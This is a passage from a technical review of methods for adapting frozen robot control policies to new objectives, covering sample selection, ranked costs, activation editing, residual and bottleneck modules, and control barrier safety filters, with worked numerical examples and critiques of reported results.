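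Yi and colleagues tested six objectives: speed, turning direction, reaching a goal, body height, lifting the left arm and lifting the right arm. Steering improved the targeted measures by 34 per cent on average. With stationary obstacles, the gains were 29 to 31 per cent for all six objectives. With moving obstacles, they were 41 to 44 per cent for speed, turning and goal-reaching, and 34 to 35 per cent for the two arm objectives. These measures are exponentials of an error, so the percentages probably do not translate directly into metres or degrees.

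Yi and colleagues suggest that arm objectives are harder because an arm posture involves more numbers than a speed or a heading, so a random sample is less likely to get them all right. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the arm objectives did equally well with stationary obstacles. Yi and colleagues also note that the policy's samples vary more around moving obstacles, which gives a wider range of samples to select from.

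The objectives also interfered with each other. When the researchers steered the robot to hold both arms in position, its score for turning, which they were not steering, fell below its unsteered level. The robot also began to sidestep past obstacles. The method selects whole trajectories, so it cannot change the arms alone. If the trajectories with good arm positions happen to turn less, the robot turns less.

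A learned score for avoiding collisions raised average success on five obstacle tasks in simulation from 72.4 to 88.3 per cent. On the real robot, 18 of 25 trials succeeded. A preference such as arm height replaces this score in the selection, so an operator who wants both has to combine them. Drawing 32 samples took about as long as drawing one, because a graphics processor handles them in parallel, and the policy planned 20 times per second.

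### Ranking objectives instead of weighting them

When two penalties are combined as a weighted sum, weights that work on one journey can fail on another. Suppose a delivery robot should stay off lawns but must never take a kerb it cannot climb. The engineer sets a penalty of 1 point per metre of grass and 10 points for a kerb. The robot correctly crosses 5 metres of grass to avoid the kerb, but if the grass is 28 metres long, it heads for the kerb and gets stuck.

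*Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (Jia and How, 2026) lets the operator rank the costs, so that no reduction in the grass cost can justify a higher kerb cost. The method works on frozen diffusion policies and on flow-matching policies, which also turn noise into actions step by step. It applies the ranking both when adjusting each candidate trajectory and when choosing among them.

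Let $g$ be the cost with priority, such as kerbs, and $f$ the preference, such as grass. Between sampling steps, the method moves each trajectory against the direction

$$d = \nabla f + \lambda \nabla g, \qquad \lambda = \max\!\left(\frac{\phi - \nabla f \cdot \nabla g}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2},\; 0\right)$$

$\phi$ is the rate at which $g$ has to fall. It is large while $g$ is high and zero once $g$ reaches zero. If reducing the grass cost already lowers the kerb cost fast enough, $\lambda$ is zero and the method adds none of the kerb gradient. Otherwise, it adds just enough to reach the required rate.

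For example, let $\nabla g = (1, 0)$, $\nabla f = (-1, 2)$ and $\phi = 0.5$. Following $\nabla f$ alone would reduce the grass cost but raise the kerb cost. The formula gives $\lambda = 1.5$ and $d = (0.5, 2)$, which lowers both costs. Peri and colleagues apply a projection with similar geometry to the network's weights during training, to protect the task from an energy objective. Here the calculation changes only a planned path.

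The second stage filters the candidates, first keeping those whose kerb cost is within a small tolerance of the lowest, then those among them with the least grass, then those that make the most progress. A path with a kerb drops out at the first filter even if it has no grass. The tolerance prevents a tiny, perhaps accidental difference in kerb cost from deciding the outcome.

In one delivery run, the method reduced the distance travelled on grass from 28.3 metres to zero. Across 60 simulated deliveries, Jia and How report that it succeeded more often and complied better with both costs than the frozen policy, and complied much better than tuned weights did. On the LIBERO manipulation tasks, where the costs stayed on a similar scale between episodes, a well-chosen fixed weight did just as well. Ranking is therefore most useful when the scale of the costs varies between jobs.

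Giving a cost higher priority does not guarantee that it stays within a limit. The gradient calculation holds only for small changes, and the filter picks the best of the available candidates even if all of them cross a kerb. Both stages also rely on predicted paths, which the real robot may not follow exactly.

### Two formulas for the same controller

An engineer may have a second network that outputs its own action distribution for the new objective, rather than a reward or a cost. *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (Hossain, Basher and colleagues, 2026) examines two ways to combine such a network with a frozen controller. A product of experts multiplies $\pi^k$ by $\rho^{1-k}$, where $\pi$ is the frozen controller's action distribution and $\rho$ is the second network's. KL-regularised steering favours actions that are likely under $\rho$, with a penalty of $\beta$ times the divergence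 from $\pi$.

The solution to the second problem is the tilting formula with $\log \rho$ as the add-on reward, which gives $\pi\,\rho^{1/\beta}$. The product of experts gives $\pi^k \rho^{1-k}$. Both weight $\pi$ and $\rho$ in the same proportion when $\beta = k/(1-k)$. For bell-curve distributions, the two results then have the same centre and differ only in spread, so a robot that always takes the central action behaves identically under both. At $k = 0.5$, Hossain and colleagues got exactly the same returns from the two formulas in all 12 combinations of robot and objective tested. An engineer can use whichever is easier to program.

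The combined centre is an average that gives narrower distributions more weight. Suppose the frozen controller's steering distribution is centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the second network's is centred at 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. At $k = 0.5$ the combined centre is 0.04, whereas a plain average would be 0.5. The second network has little influence because its distribution is so wide. If its standard deviation were also 0.1, the combined centre would move to 0.5, even if the second network was wrong.

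Hossain and colleagues tested this protection by damaging the second network. The frozen controller alone had an average return of 1,410.5.

| Second network | Used alone | Plain average | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 86.3 | 164.2 | 1,499.8 |
| Too little training | 200.4 | 753.3 | 1,110.0 |
| Trained, then noise added to its weights | 193.8 | 362.0 | 639.6 |

The paper describes the result as graceful degradation, but that description fits only the random network. With the undertrained network the robot lost about a fifth of its return, and with the noisy one more than half, though the product always did better than the plain average. A likely explanation is that noise in the weights can make a network's output wrong without making it more uncertain. An operator who suspects the second network is faulty would do better to switch it off.

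### The limit set by the frozen controller

Even with an undamaged second network, the results were mixed. Hossain and colleagues tested objectives that favoured speed, low effort or a balance of the two. Steering improved four of the 12 combinations of robot and objective by 55 to 144 points, left five about the same and harmed three. The three losses, all with the speed objective, were much larger, at 291, 878 and 2,030 points. These figures use the best setting found for each combination, so they overstate the method's performance.

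A further test used frozen controllers that had learned from recordings that included expert behaviour. Steering reduced their return in eight of nine combinations at four settings of $k$, and in all nine at $k = 0.9$. On a simulated two-legged walker with the speed objective, the frozen controller had a return of 4,920. Steering at $k = 0.9$, where the second network has the least influence, reduced this to 78 because the robot soon fell over. With controllers trained on weaker recordings, steering at $k = 0.9$ made no clear difference in seven of nine combinations.

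Two maze tasks were at the other extreme. The frozen controller solved none of its 125 episodes in either maze, and the steering methods solved none either.

Hossain and colleagues attribute both results to the frozen controller's limited competence, but the causes seem to differ. In the mazes, the controller offered no useful actions for the module to select. The expert walker was skilled, but its fast gait apparently depended on precise actions, and small changes at every step disrupted it. The product of experts also evaluates each action separately, without the look-ahead of $Q_R$ or a planner, so it could not account for a slightly different step now leading to a fall later.

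They list several warning signs an engineer could look for in advance, such as a return already close to the maximum or large disagreements between the two distributions, but have not turned these into a tested check. Judging by the walker, a simple trial would be to add small random changes to the base controller's actions in simulation and see whether the robot stays up.

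## Steering modules trained for the new objective

Reweighting helps little when the base controller almost never takes the actions required for a new objective. An engineer can instead freeze the base controller and train a steering module by reinforcement learning, with a reward for the new objective. The module is trained in the simulator, as a new controller would be, so it can learn small changes whose benefits appear only seconds later.

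### Three places to attach the module

Let $s$ be what the module observes and $u$ the action the base controller would take. The table shows three ways a module can alter the robot's actual action $a$.

| Place | Equation | What the module outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Finished action | $a = u + \Delta u(s)$ | A correction $\Delta u$ to each command |
| Starting noise | $a = D(s, w)$ | The noise $w$ that a frozen diffusion policy $D$ turns into an action |
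| Inner activation | $a = G(x')$ | The edits that turn an activation $x$ into $x'$ before it enters the remaining frozen layers $G$ |

The easiest module to attach is one that adds a correction, called a *residual action*, to the base controller's action, because it needs no access to the network's internals. If the base controller sets a rotor's thrust to 0.50 and the engineer limits corrections to 0.05, the module can choose any thrust from 0.45 to 0.55. That range can include commands that the base controller would never give.

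Training is difficult at first because the module's corrections are mostly random, and random changes to individual motor commands tend to shake the robot without producing a new way of moving. A wide limit on the corrections also lets the module override the commands that keep the robot upright, while a narrow limit may make the corrections too small to achieve the new objective.

When a module changes the noise or an activation, the frozen network still computes the final commands, so a random change is more likely to produce a different but coordinated movement. However, the module is limited to commands that the frozen network can generate.

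### Choosing the starting noise

If a diffusion policy adds no randomness while denoising, the same observation and starting noise always give the same action. Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues use this in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (2025) to treat the frozen policy as part of the robot's environment. A steering module picks a noise vector, the policy converts it to an action, the robot carries it out, and the module receives the reward. Almost any reinforcement learning algorithm can train the module without access to the policy's weights. In some of their tests on real robots, the success rate rose from 20 to 90 per cent in fewer than 50 episodes.

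Different noise vectors can lead to the same action, so the robot needs less practice than if it had to try every vector. One critic learns the value of real actions from recorded experience. A second critic learns the value of noise vectors by running each through the frozen policy and copying the first critic's estimate for the resulting action.

The method depends on how strongly the action responds to the noise. Suppose a policy outputs a single command, $0.5 + 0.3w$, where $w$ is the noise. Ordinary noise mostly lies between −2 and 2, and within that range the module can reach any command from −0.1 to 1.1. If the policy instead outputs $0.5 + 0.01w$, the module can only reach commands from 0.48 to 0.52.

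Tang, He and colleagues (2026) found in *AWLS* that a policy can lose this sensitivity late in imitation training, after its task performance has stopped improving. They measured sensitivity by how much the action changed when they nudged the noise. From the saved versions whose imitation error was close to the final version's, they froze the most sensitive one. Steering that version achieved an average success rate of 62.2 per cent on four simulated robot-hand tasks, 8.2 points higher than steering the version with the best imitation score. An engineer who plans to steer a policy later therefore has reason to keep several versions from its training.

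A module can also choose noise that the policy was never trained on. Reaching a command of 2.0 in the first example requires $w = 5$, and only about one random draw in 3.5 million exceeds 5. A real network's response to such a value is unpredictable. *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* (Simsir and Oguz, 2026) reports that performance on HalfCheetah fell as a module trained with Wagenmaker and colleagues' method chose increasingly large noise.

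They therefore train the module to adjust a random draw $\varepsilon$ and limit the average size of the adjustment:

$$w = \varepsilon + \Delta(s, \varepsilon), \qquad \text{average of } \lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \le \delta$$

The algorithm enforces the limit by adjusting a weight on $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$, as it would for a limit on energy. In most of the experiments, $\delta$ is 0.35, which keeps the new noise distribution within an estimated KL divergence of about 0.18 from the ordinary one. That is slightly less than the 0.25 in the earlier example of a quadrotor avoiding a person. Because the noise is still drawn at random, the robot's behavior also stays more varied. In a test with four equally good goals, a module that replaced the noise entirely could settle on only some of them.

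With the limit in place, returns were up to 25 per cent higher than those of earlier methods. These experiments improved performance on tasks the policy already attempted. An objective that requires unfamiliar behaviour may need a larger $\delta$, and noise steering may not achieve it at all. Tang and colleagues state that their method is not designed to create skills missing from the demonstrations.

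### How CLAE edits activations

The square formations described earlier came from closed-loop affine activation editing (CLAE), the method of Das and colleagues. "Affine" means each edit is a multiplication and an addition, and "closed-loop" means the module recomputes the edit at every step from the robot's current situation. An engineer sets up the method in three stages.

The first step is to choose a layer and record its activations. Das and colleagues chose the point where the quadrotor network first combines information about the robot, its neighbours and the obstacles. They recorded the 30-number activation there while the base controller flew as usual.

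Each of the 30 numbers may mix several kinds of information, so changing one could have many side effects. In the second stage, the researchers train a *sparse autoencoder*, which has two parts. An encoder $E$ converts the activation $x$ into a list of features $\ell$, and a decoder $D$ rebuilds the activation from them. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - D(E(x))\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\ell_j|$$

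The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second pushes features towards zero, so that only a few active features describe each activation. This stage uses no reward and does not depend on the new objective.

The third stage selects the features to edit. For formation flight, the researchers measure how well each group holds a square and how far apart its robots are, then correlate every feature with these measures on several sets of flights. A feature's score is the average size of its correlation minus the standard deviation across the sets. A feature with correlations of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 scores 0.6. One with 0.9, 0.9 and 0 has the same average but scores only 0.18, because the relationship disappears in one set. The module edits the features with the highest scores.

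In flight, the module outputs a multiplier $m_j$ and an offset $c_j$ for each selected feature:

$$\ell'_j = m_j\,\ell_j + c_j$$

With a multiplier of 3 and an offset of 0.05, a feature of 0.20 becomes 0.65. The other features do not change. The decoder converts the edited list back into 30 numbers, and the remaining frozen layers compute the thrusts from them. Each of the eight robots runs the same module on its own inputs.

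Nobody knows in advance which edits produce a square, so the module learns them in simulation with proximal policy optimisation. Multipliers must lie between 0.5 and 10 and offsets between −0.1 and 0.1. To stay within these ranges, the module draws its edits from a beta distribution, which is bounded at both ends, unlike the usual normal distribution.

This choice was essential. After training with an ordinary bell curve, only 2.6 per cent of episodes were free of collisions, and none were when the bell curve was squashed into the permitted ranges. Limiting the size of the edits is therefore not enough to make training work.

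A module that sets every multiplier to 1 and every offset to 0 does not quite restore the base controller, because the autoencoder rebuilds the activation with small errors. In the formation task, these errors lowered the share of collision-free episodes from 99.5 to 99.1 per cent. The operator also has to bypass the autoencoder to restore the base controller exactly.

### The module has reward weights too

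CLAE does not spare the engineer the work of choosing weights. In the formation task, each robot's reward at every step is

$$r = 1 \cdot r_{\text{shape}} + 1 \cdot r_{\text{goal}} + 2 \cdot r_{\text{stab}} - 50 \cdot C$$

The shape term penalises departures from the square. The goal term is the negative of the robot's distance from its goal divided by its starting distance. The stability term is −1 whenever $C$, a score for crashes and contacts, is above zero.

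The shape term weights the error of the whole group at 0.6 and the error around the individual robot at 0.4. The individual error combines distances to teammates, weighted at 0.75, and distance to the group's centre, weighted at 0.25.

For example, suppose four robots fly in a perfect square with sides of 60 centimetres instead of 50. The group error is 0.2 and the individual error is 0.5, so the shape penalty is $0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.32$ per step. A robot halfway to its goal loses another 0.5. A contact with a score of 1 adds a penalty of 52, which equals the shape penalty for about 160 steps in the oversized square.

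With a much smaller goal weight, the robots might hold a square without moving anywhere. Das and colleagues chose their weights through preliminary tuning, and each objective needed its own set of terms. The search for weights is the same as when retraining the controller, except that each attempt trains only the module.

### Formation and velocity results

Das and colleagues compared several steering methods on 1,000 simulated set-ups per task. In the velocity task, each robot had to follow a changing speed and direction computed by a separate planner. Formation error is the average relative error of the six horizontal distances between robots in a group of four, so it ignores differences in height. A robot counts as reaching its goal if it ends within 0.8 metres of the goal without colliding.

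| Method | Formation error | Episodes without collision | Robots at goal | Velocity error (m/s) | Episodes without collision | Robots at goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base controller | 0.280 | 99.5% | 99.7% | 0.322 | 99.0% | 88.8% |
| Residual actions | 0.247 | 94.6% | 94.4% | 0.269 | 87.7% | 0.1% |
| Constant shift of one feature | 0.466 | 22.3% | 0% | 0.305 | 99.0% | 88.2% |
| Edit from a linear probe | 0.315 | 95.8% | 97.2% | 0.294 | 99.0% | 83.6% |
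| CLAE, multipliers only | 0.276 | 99.2% | 98.9% | 0.318 | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| CLAE, offsets only | 0.096 | 76.4% | 81.4% | 0.129 | 80.6% | 85.7% |
| CLAE | 0.086 | 98.5% | 99.4% | 0.085 | 98.7% | 89.9% |

On a side half a metre long, CLAE's formation error is about 4 centimetres, compared with 14 for the base controller. Navigation was hardly any worse. The paper describes the overall velocity error as an average over three axes, yet it is larger than the error on any single axis. The error on each axis also fell to between a quarter and about a third of its former value, so the improvement does not depend on how the overall figure was calculated.

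Multipliers alone had little effect, probably because a sparse autoencoder leaves many features at zero, which multiplying cannot change. Offsets can activate these features, and alone they produced most of the full edit's steering effect, but about a quarter of formation episodes included a collision. Adding multipliers nearly eliminated these collisions, possibly because a multiplier keeps an edit in proportion to a feature that is already active.

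Residual actions were trained with the same inputs, reward, algorithm and number of simulated steps as CLAE. In the velocity task they reduced the error somewhat, but almost no robot reached its goal, and robots finished 3.17 metres away on average. The velocity reward has no goal term, so a robot reaches the goal only by following the planned velocities closely. A steady error of 0.2 metres per second adds up to 3 metres over a 15-second flight.

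The comparison may favour CLAE, because a reward tuned until one kind of module works may not suit another. It also covers only residual corrections to rotor thrusts, where a small mistake can quickly destabilise the robot.

The two simpler activation edits come from work on large robot models. One adds the same shift to the activation at every step. In a formation, a robot to the left of its place has to move right and a robot to the right has to move left, so no constant shift can correct both. The other uses a *linear probe*, a simple formula that estimates a quantity, such as speed, from the activation, and makes the smallest edit that brings the estimate to a target. This method responds to the robot's situation, but it isn't trained on the results of its edits.

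When the module edited all 30 numbers directly, without the autoencoder, formation error rose to 0.797 and only 12.7 per cent of robots reached their goals. In the same study, CLAE held formation better than fine-tuning or training from scratch. The module also helped robots avoid camera zones, an objective absent from the base controller's training, cutting sightings per episode from 3,597 to 1,151.

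Noise steering did worse than CLAE in all three tasks, but this is weak evidence about the methods themselves. The quadrotor controller has no noise input, so Das and colleagues first trained a diffusion policy to imitate it on 10,000 episodes. Before steering, this copy flew 79.6 per cent of formation episodes without a collision, compared with 99.5 per cent for the original, and 48 per cent of velocity episodes. Steering reduced the copy's formation error from 0.297 to 0.241, but also lowered its collision-free share to 70.2 per cent. A fair test would need a diffusion policy that flies as well as the original controller.

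In flights with real Crazyflie quadrotors, the team split around an obstacle under the base controller but stayed together with the steering module. These flights were demonstrations without measured formation errors, and the robots were given the obstacles' positions in advance.

### Predicting success and causing it

A feature can correlate with a behaviour without controlling it. Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *RoboIRS* when they steered a large vision-language-action model with a fixed direction for each task. To find the direction, they recorded activations in up to ten successful and ten failed attempts, then trained a linear classifier to detect failure. The classifier's weights define the direction. During a new attempt, the method adds a multiple of this direction to the activation, in proportion to the activation's size.

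On 15 simulated tasks, average success rose from 44.4 to 66.2 per cent, while steering in a random direction made no difference. But in five of the twelve tasks that improved, and in both tasks on a real robot, the researchers had to push activations towards what the classifier recognised as failure. They found the right sign and strength for each task by testing.

A direction that helps on one task may also fail on a similar one. In one room, the robot tended to pick up butter instead of soup, and steering raised its success from 39.3 to 90 per cent. In another, it confused the soup with salad dressing, and the same direction lowered its success from 59.3 to 46 per cent.

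CLAE uses correlation only to list candidate features, then uses reinforcement learning to test what editing them does. This requires far more practice than twenty recorded attempts. A fixed direction needs less practice and may be enough if the robot already has the right behaviour and mainly needs to choose it more often.

### Making obstacles seem closer

In their 2025 collision study, Das and colleagues tried to make the controller react to danger earlier. Their method, Latent Activation Editing, gives it the activation it would normally have a moment later, closer to a crash.

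The classifier that flags dangerous activations was trained on data in which all activations from the last 250 steps (2.5 seconds) before a collision were labelled unsafe. A small recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, learned to predict how these activations change before a collision.

After the classifier flags three activations in a row, the recurrent network predicts the activation 10 steps ahead. The module replaces the parts of the current activation that describe neighbours and obstacles with their predicted values. The frozen layers then respond as if the obstacle were a tenth of a second closer, so the robot begins to avoid it sooner.

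Over 2,600 set-ups chosen because the base controller collided in them, total collisions fell from 5,623 to 583, and 2,175 set-ups had none. These figures do not describe ordinary flights, and choosing set-ups this way may exaggerate the benefit. The simulator repeated each flight exactly, and disturbing a flight that is certain to end in a collision can sometimes prevent it by luck. An edit that only compressed and rebuilt flagged activations removed a third of the collisions. The improvement persisted when the researchers replayed the set-ups with random noise in the simulator.

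The share of robots that reached their goals safely rose only from 58 to 64 per cent. Only 425 set-ups still had a collision, which can account for at most 16 per cent of the robots. About a fifth of all robots must therefore have missed their goals without a collision in their set-up, and counting only collisions would overlook these failures.

Editing more of the activation was disastrous:

| Edit | Total collisions |
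|---|---|
| None | 5,623 |
| Neighbour and obstacle parts, 10 steps ahead | 583 |
| Whole activation, 10 steps ahead | 67,951 |
| Neighbour and obstacle parts, 30 steps ahead | 60,547 |

The whole activation includes information about the robot's own motion, such as its tilt and rate of rotation. Suppose a quadrotor leans 10 degrees to the left, but the predicted activation corresponds to 20 degrees. The frozen layers set the rotors to correct a 20-degree lean, which pushes the robot too hard to the right. The next prediction is wrong too, and the errors can build up within a fraction of a second. By contrast, overestimating how close an obstacle is usually just makes the robot turn early.

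Das and colleagues also edited a later layer, where information about the robot's motion has already mixed with information about its surroundings. The result was even worse. An engineer should therefore find out which numbers describe the robot's own motion before editing any of them.

The 30-step prediction leaves the robot's own motion alone. It fails instead because the predicted activations drift away from those the controller normally produces, so the later layers respond unpredictably. Predicting 5 steps ahead was safer than predicting 30, but less effective than predicting 10.

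The study also tried editing individual features from a sparse autoencoder, which left 2,896 collisions, and the results depended heavily on the settings. Das and colleagues suspected that some of the features also carried information about the robot's own motion. CLAE later used such features successfully with the same controller, but its module learned from the crashes that its edits caused. These edits can still affect the robot's own motion, and the collisions that occurred with offsets alone show that a crash penalty does not always prevent harm.

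### Smoother corrections through a bottleneck

Residual actions can also make a robot's movements jerky. Yu and colleagues compared them with edits to a *bottleneck*, a short list of numbers through which the observation has to pass before it reaches the part of the network that generates actions. Their module changes the bottleneck values $z$ to

$$\tilde z = z + \lambda\,\Delta z$$

where $\Delta z$ is the learned correction and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The bottleneck usually has 8 to 32 numbers, and each correction influences a whole sequence of actions. An engineer can add a bottleneck to an existing frozen policy, but needs access to its inner layers and some demonstrations of the task.

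Both methods were tested on 150 starting layouts of a simulated task in which a robot arm places a square nut over a peg. *Jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes, was measured only in successful attempts.

| Controller | Success | Average jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|
| Base controller | 37.3% | 10.0 |
| Residual actions | 90.7% | 32.3 |
| Residual actions, commands averaged over four steps | 90.0% | 27.5 |
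| Residual actions, strong smoothness penalty in training | 73.3% | 19.2 |
| Bottleneck edits | 98.7% | 19.7 |

Bottleneck edits gave about the same jerk as residual actions with a strong smoothness penalty, but a far higher success rate. With a weaker penalty, residual actions reached 96 per cent success, but jerk was still 29.7. Bottleneck edits probably did better because they leave the frozen network to generate the whole sequence of actions, and it learned from demonstrations with few sudden movements.

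The steered robot still moved with twice the jerk of the base controller. Training rewarded only success, so the smoothness was a by-product of where the module acted. If smooth movement is the new objective, the engineer would need to add a reward term for it.

The correction's strength, $\lambda$, also needs tuning. On the same task, final success was 98 per cent with $\lambda = 0.2$, 86 per cent with 0.1 and 74 per cent with 0.5. At 0.1 the robot learned slowly, and at 0.5 the edited values probably moved too far from those the frozen network could use. Correcting the full internal description of the observation, without a bottleneck, worked less well and became less stable as the corrections grew.

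Yu and colleagues also trained modules directly on real robots, which took 3.5 to 12.5 hours of practice per task. Training a module to flip a model of a fried egg took 1,350 attempts. An engineer without a simulator can therefore train such a module if the robot can fail hundreds of times without damage.

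## Reward penalties and run-time filters when the new objective is safety

When the new objective is a limit, such as never coming within 20 centimetres of a wall, an engineer can retrain the controller with a penalty for each violation. Alternatively, the engineer can leave the controller frozen and add a safety filter, which changes a command only when it would lead to a violation. Some researchers combine the two by training the controller with the filter in place.

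### Penalties for violations

The simplest penalty subtracts a fixed amount at every step on which the robot is over the limit. Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$r_{\text{safety}} = -k\,\phi$$

where $\phi$ is 1 if the robot breaks any limit at that step and 0 otherwise. They use it to train a filter, but the same term works in a controller's reward.

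The penalty is the same whatever the size of the violation. A robot that has to stay 20 centimetres from a wall loses as much reward at 19 centimetres as at 1 centimetre. It also loses nothing for rushing towards the wall before it crosses the limit, so it can learn from the penalty only by crossing the limit during training.

The penalty also has to be large enough to outweigh the reward for breaking the safety limit. Suppose a shortcut earns a delivery robot 2 extra points per trip but takes it over the limit for one step on 1 trip in 100. With a penalty of 100 points, the average penalty is only 1 point per trip, so the best controller takes the shortcut. The penalty must exceed 200 for the longer route to score higher. If the penalty is very large, the robot may learn to stay much farther from the limit than necessary.

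Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, tested a low and a high penalty on two simulated tasks in which following the path exactly would break the safety limit. A vehicle had to stay within 1.8 metres of a centre line while following a path that swung 2.5 metres to each side of it. A quadrotor had to stay below a 3-metre ceiling while following a vertical loop that reached 3.5 metres. The researchers also trained controllers with a safety filter. They did ten training runs for each method and 1,000 test episodes per run.

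| Controller | Vehicle: episodes without violation | Vehicle: sideways error | Quadrotor: episodes without violation | Quadrotor: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| High penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Trained with a filter | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

With the high penalty, the vehicle never broke its limit in 10,000 episodes, and the quadrotor's worst violation was 4 millimetres. But these test results don't guarantee safety, and the vehicle's tracking error was twice that of the filtered controller. The low-penalty quadrotor also tracked the loop less accurately than the filtered one, even though it often flew through the ceiling, so the filtered controller's advantage can't come only from how it handles the limit. Its filter contains an exact model of the quadrotor, which may have made the task easier to learn.

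### Control barrier functions

Many safety filters use a *control barrier function*, $h$. This is a function of the robot's state that is positive inside the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. To qualify, it must leave the robot at least one available command in every state that satisfies

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

where $\alpha$ is a rate that the engineer chooses. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general definition, of which this is the simplest case. The condition lets $h$ fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero. If $h$ starts positive and the condition always holds, $h$ never becomes negative.

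Suppose a robot is 0.5 metres from a wall and must stay 0.2 metres away. Then $h = 0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$. Approaching the wall at speed $v$ makes $h$ fall at rate $v$, so with $\alpha = 2$ per second the condition becomes

$$-v \ge -2 \times 0.3, \qquad \text{or} \qquad v \le 0.6 \text{ m/s}$$

If the controller commands 1.0 metre per second, the filter sends 0.6 to the motors. A command of 0.4 passes through unchanged.

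The filter repeats this calculation at every step. At 0.3 metres from the wall, $h$ is 0.1 and the robot may approach at no more than 0.2 metres per second. If the controller keeps commanding 1.0 metres per second, the robot is about 4 centimetres from the limit after one second and continues to approach it without crossing. If something pushes the robot 5 centimetres over the limit, it must back away at 0.1 metres per second or faster.

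A robot that moves in several directions has many safe commands to choose from, and the filter picks the one closest to the controller's. For a single limit, Yang and colleagues give a direct formula. Let $a$ be the gradient of $h$ and let $b = -\alpha h$. If $a \cdot v$ is less than $b$, the filter sends

$$v_{\text{safe}} = v + \frac{b - a \cdot v}{\lVert a \rVert^2}\, a$$

In the wall example, a command has the form (speed towards the wall, speed along the wall), with $a = (-1, 0)$ and $b = -0.6$. For a command of (1.0, 0.5), $a \cdot v$ is −1.0, which is 0.4 below the minimum, $b$. The filter adds $0.4 \times (-1, 0)$ and sends (0.6, 0.5), so the robot slows its approach but keeps its speed along the wall.

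The engineer still has to tune $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 5$, the robot could approach at up to 1.5 metres per second from the same position, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ at only 0.15. In theory every positive $\alpha$ keeps the robot inside the limit, but in practice a large one requires hard braking close to it.

### What the guarantee depends on

The calculation assumes that the robot moves at exactly the speed the filter sends. A walking robot that lags behind its commands or slips can cross the limit even with the filter running. The filter must also update often enough. At 50 updates per second, $h$ shrinks by at most 4 per cent per step in the wall example. At one update per second, the robot would drive 0.6 metres towards a limit 0.3 metres away before the next update.

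Errors in the state estimate affect the filter just as directly. If the distance sensor reads 10 centimetres too high, the robot ends up 10 centimetres from the wall instead of 20. An engineer can cover a known error by adding a margin to the limit, but random noise also makes the permitted speed fluctuate. Yang and colleagues mention noisy estimates as an obstacle to running such filters on real humanoids.

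The motors must also be able to carry out the filtered command. A robot moving at 0.6 metres per second that can brake at no more than 0.5 metres per second squared needs 0.36 metres to stop, so it overshoots the limit by 6 centimetres. Distance minus 0.2 is not a valid barrier function for this robot, because in some states no available command satisfies the condition. A valid one would have to include the robot's speed.

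*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of ignoring this limit. A simulated point with limited acceleration had to stay inside a region while its reward drew it outside. The researchers trained controllers through a barrier filter that ignored the acceleration limit. With $\alpha = 0.5$, 99.95 per cent of episodes were safe, but the return was −241, lower than the best safe controller's −219. With $\alpha = 3$, no episode was safe.

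Yun and colleagues avoid writing the barrier function by hand by having their filter simulate a backup controller at each step. The filter permits a command only if the backup could then bring the robot to a small region of proven safety within a fixed time, without breaking the limit. This automatically accounts for braking. The guarantee requires a known model of the robot, a starting state from which the backup can recover, and a fast enough control rate.

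How much the filter reduces performance depends on its backup controller. The quadrotor's position error was 1.34 metres with a hand-designed backup and 0.59 metres with a learned one. With a hand-written barrier function, the error was 3.71 metres, because that filter could correct only the thrust and did not use the quadrotor's ability to rotate. Both hand-designed versions tracked the loop less accurately than the high-penalty controller, so an overly restrictive filter can reduce performance more than a penalty does.

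A filter that only searches for a safe command has nothing to send when none exists. Yin and colleagues tested such a filter on a simulated cart balancing a pole. When they disturbed the controller's commands strongly enough, the filter failed because its optimisation had no solution. With a smaller disturbance and a moving target, the system broke a limit on 68 per cent of steps with the filter and 23 per cent without it. Either the filter's linear approximation of the cart or its limited look-ahead could be responsible.

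In Zhang and colleagues' method, a network learns to predict the worst violation that will follow each command. A second network, the filter, makes small corrections when a safe command exists and reduces the predicted harm when none does. In simulation, a humanoid learned to fall away from a nearby protected area when pushed. It stayed out of the area in 85.5 per cent of episodes, compared with 21.5 per cent without safety training or a filter. The predictions can be wrong, so the filter offers no formal guarantee.

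### Training with a penalty, a filter or both

Yang and colleagues compared penalties and filters on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among randomly placed obstacles. The ordinary reward gave up to 20 points per step for progress and subtracted 1 for a collision. They added a penalty based on the barrier function, a filter during training, or both.

The barrier penalty applies before any collision, whenever the controller commands the robot to approach an obstacle too fast. With the paper's settings, the command of 1.0 metre per second in the wall example would lower the reward by about 87 points in a single step. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal without a collision in 1,000 test environments.

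| Training | Filter on at run time | Filter off at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | not tested | 51.4% |
| With barrier penalty | not tested | 91.9% |
| With filter | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| With both | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When the filter was removed, the controller trained with only the filter did worse than the ordinary controller. The filter had corrected every dangerous command during training and the reward did not penalise those commands, so nothing in training discouraged the controller from giving them. If such a filter fails or an operator switches it off, the robot is more dangerous than it would be with the ordinary controller.

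Without a filter at run time, training with both the barrier penalty and the filter was only 0.8 points better than training with the penalty alone, a difference that could be chance. The gap grew to about 4 points when the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's movement. The controller trained with both still failed in about 7 per cent of environments without its filter, so the filter should stay on if the limit is strict.

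The study also ran controllers trained with both on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. The robot walked around obstacles without a run-time filter, even when its speed command pointed straight at them. It also climbed 30-centimetre steps on which an ordinary controller stumbled. The study did not report success counts for these demonstrations.

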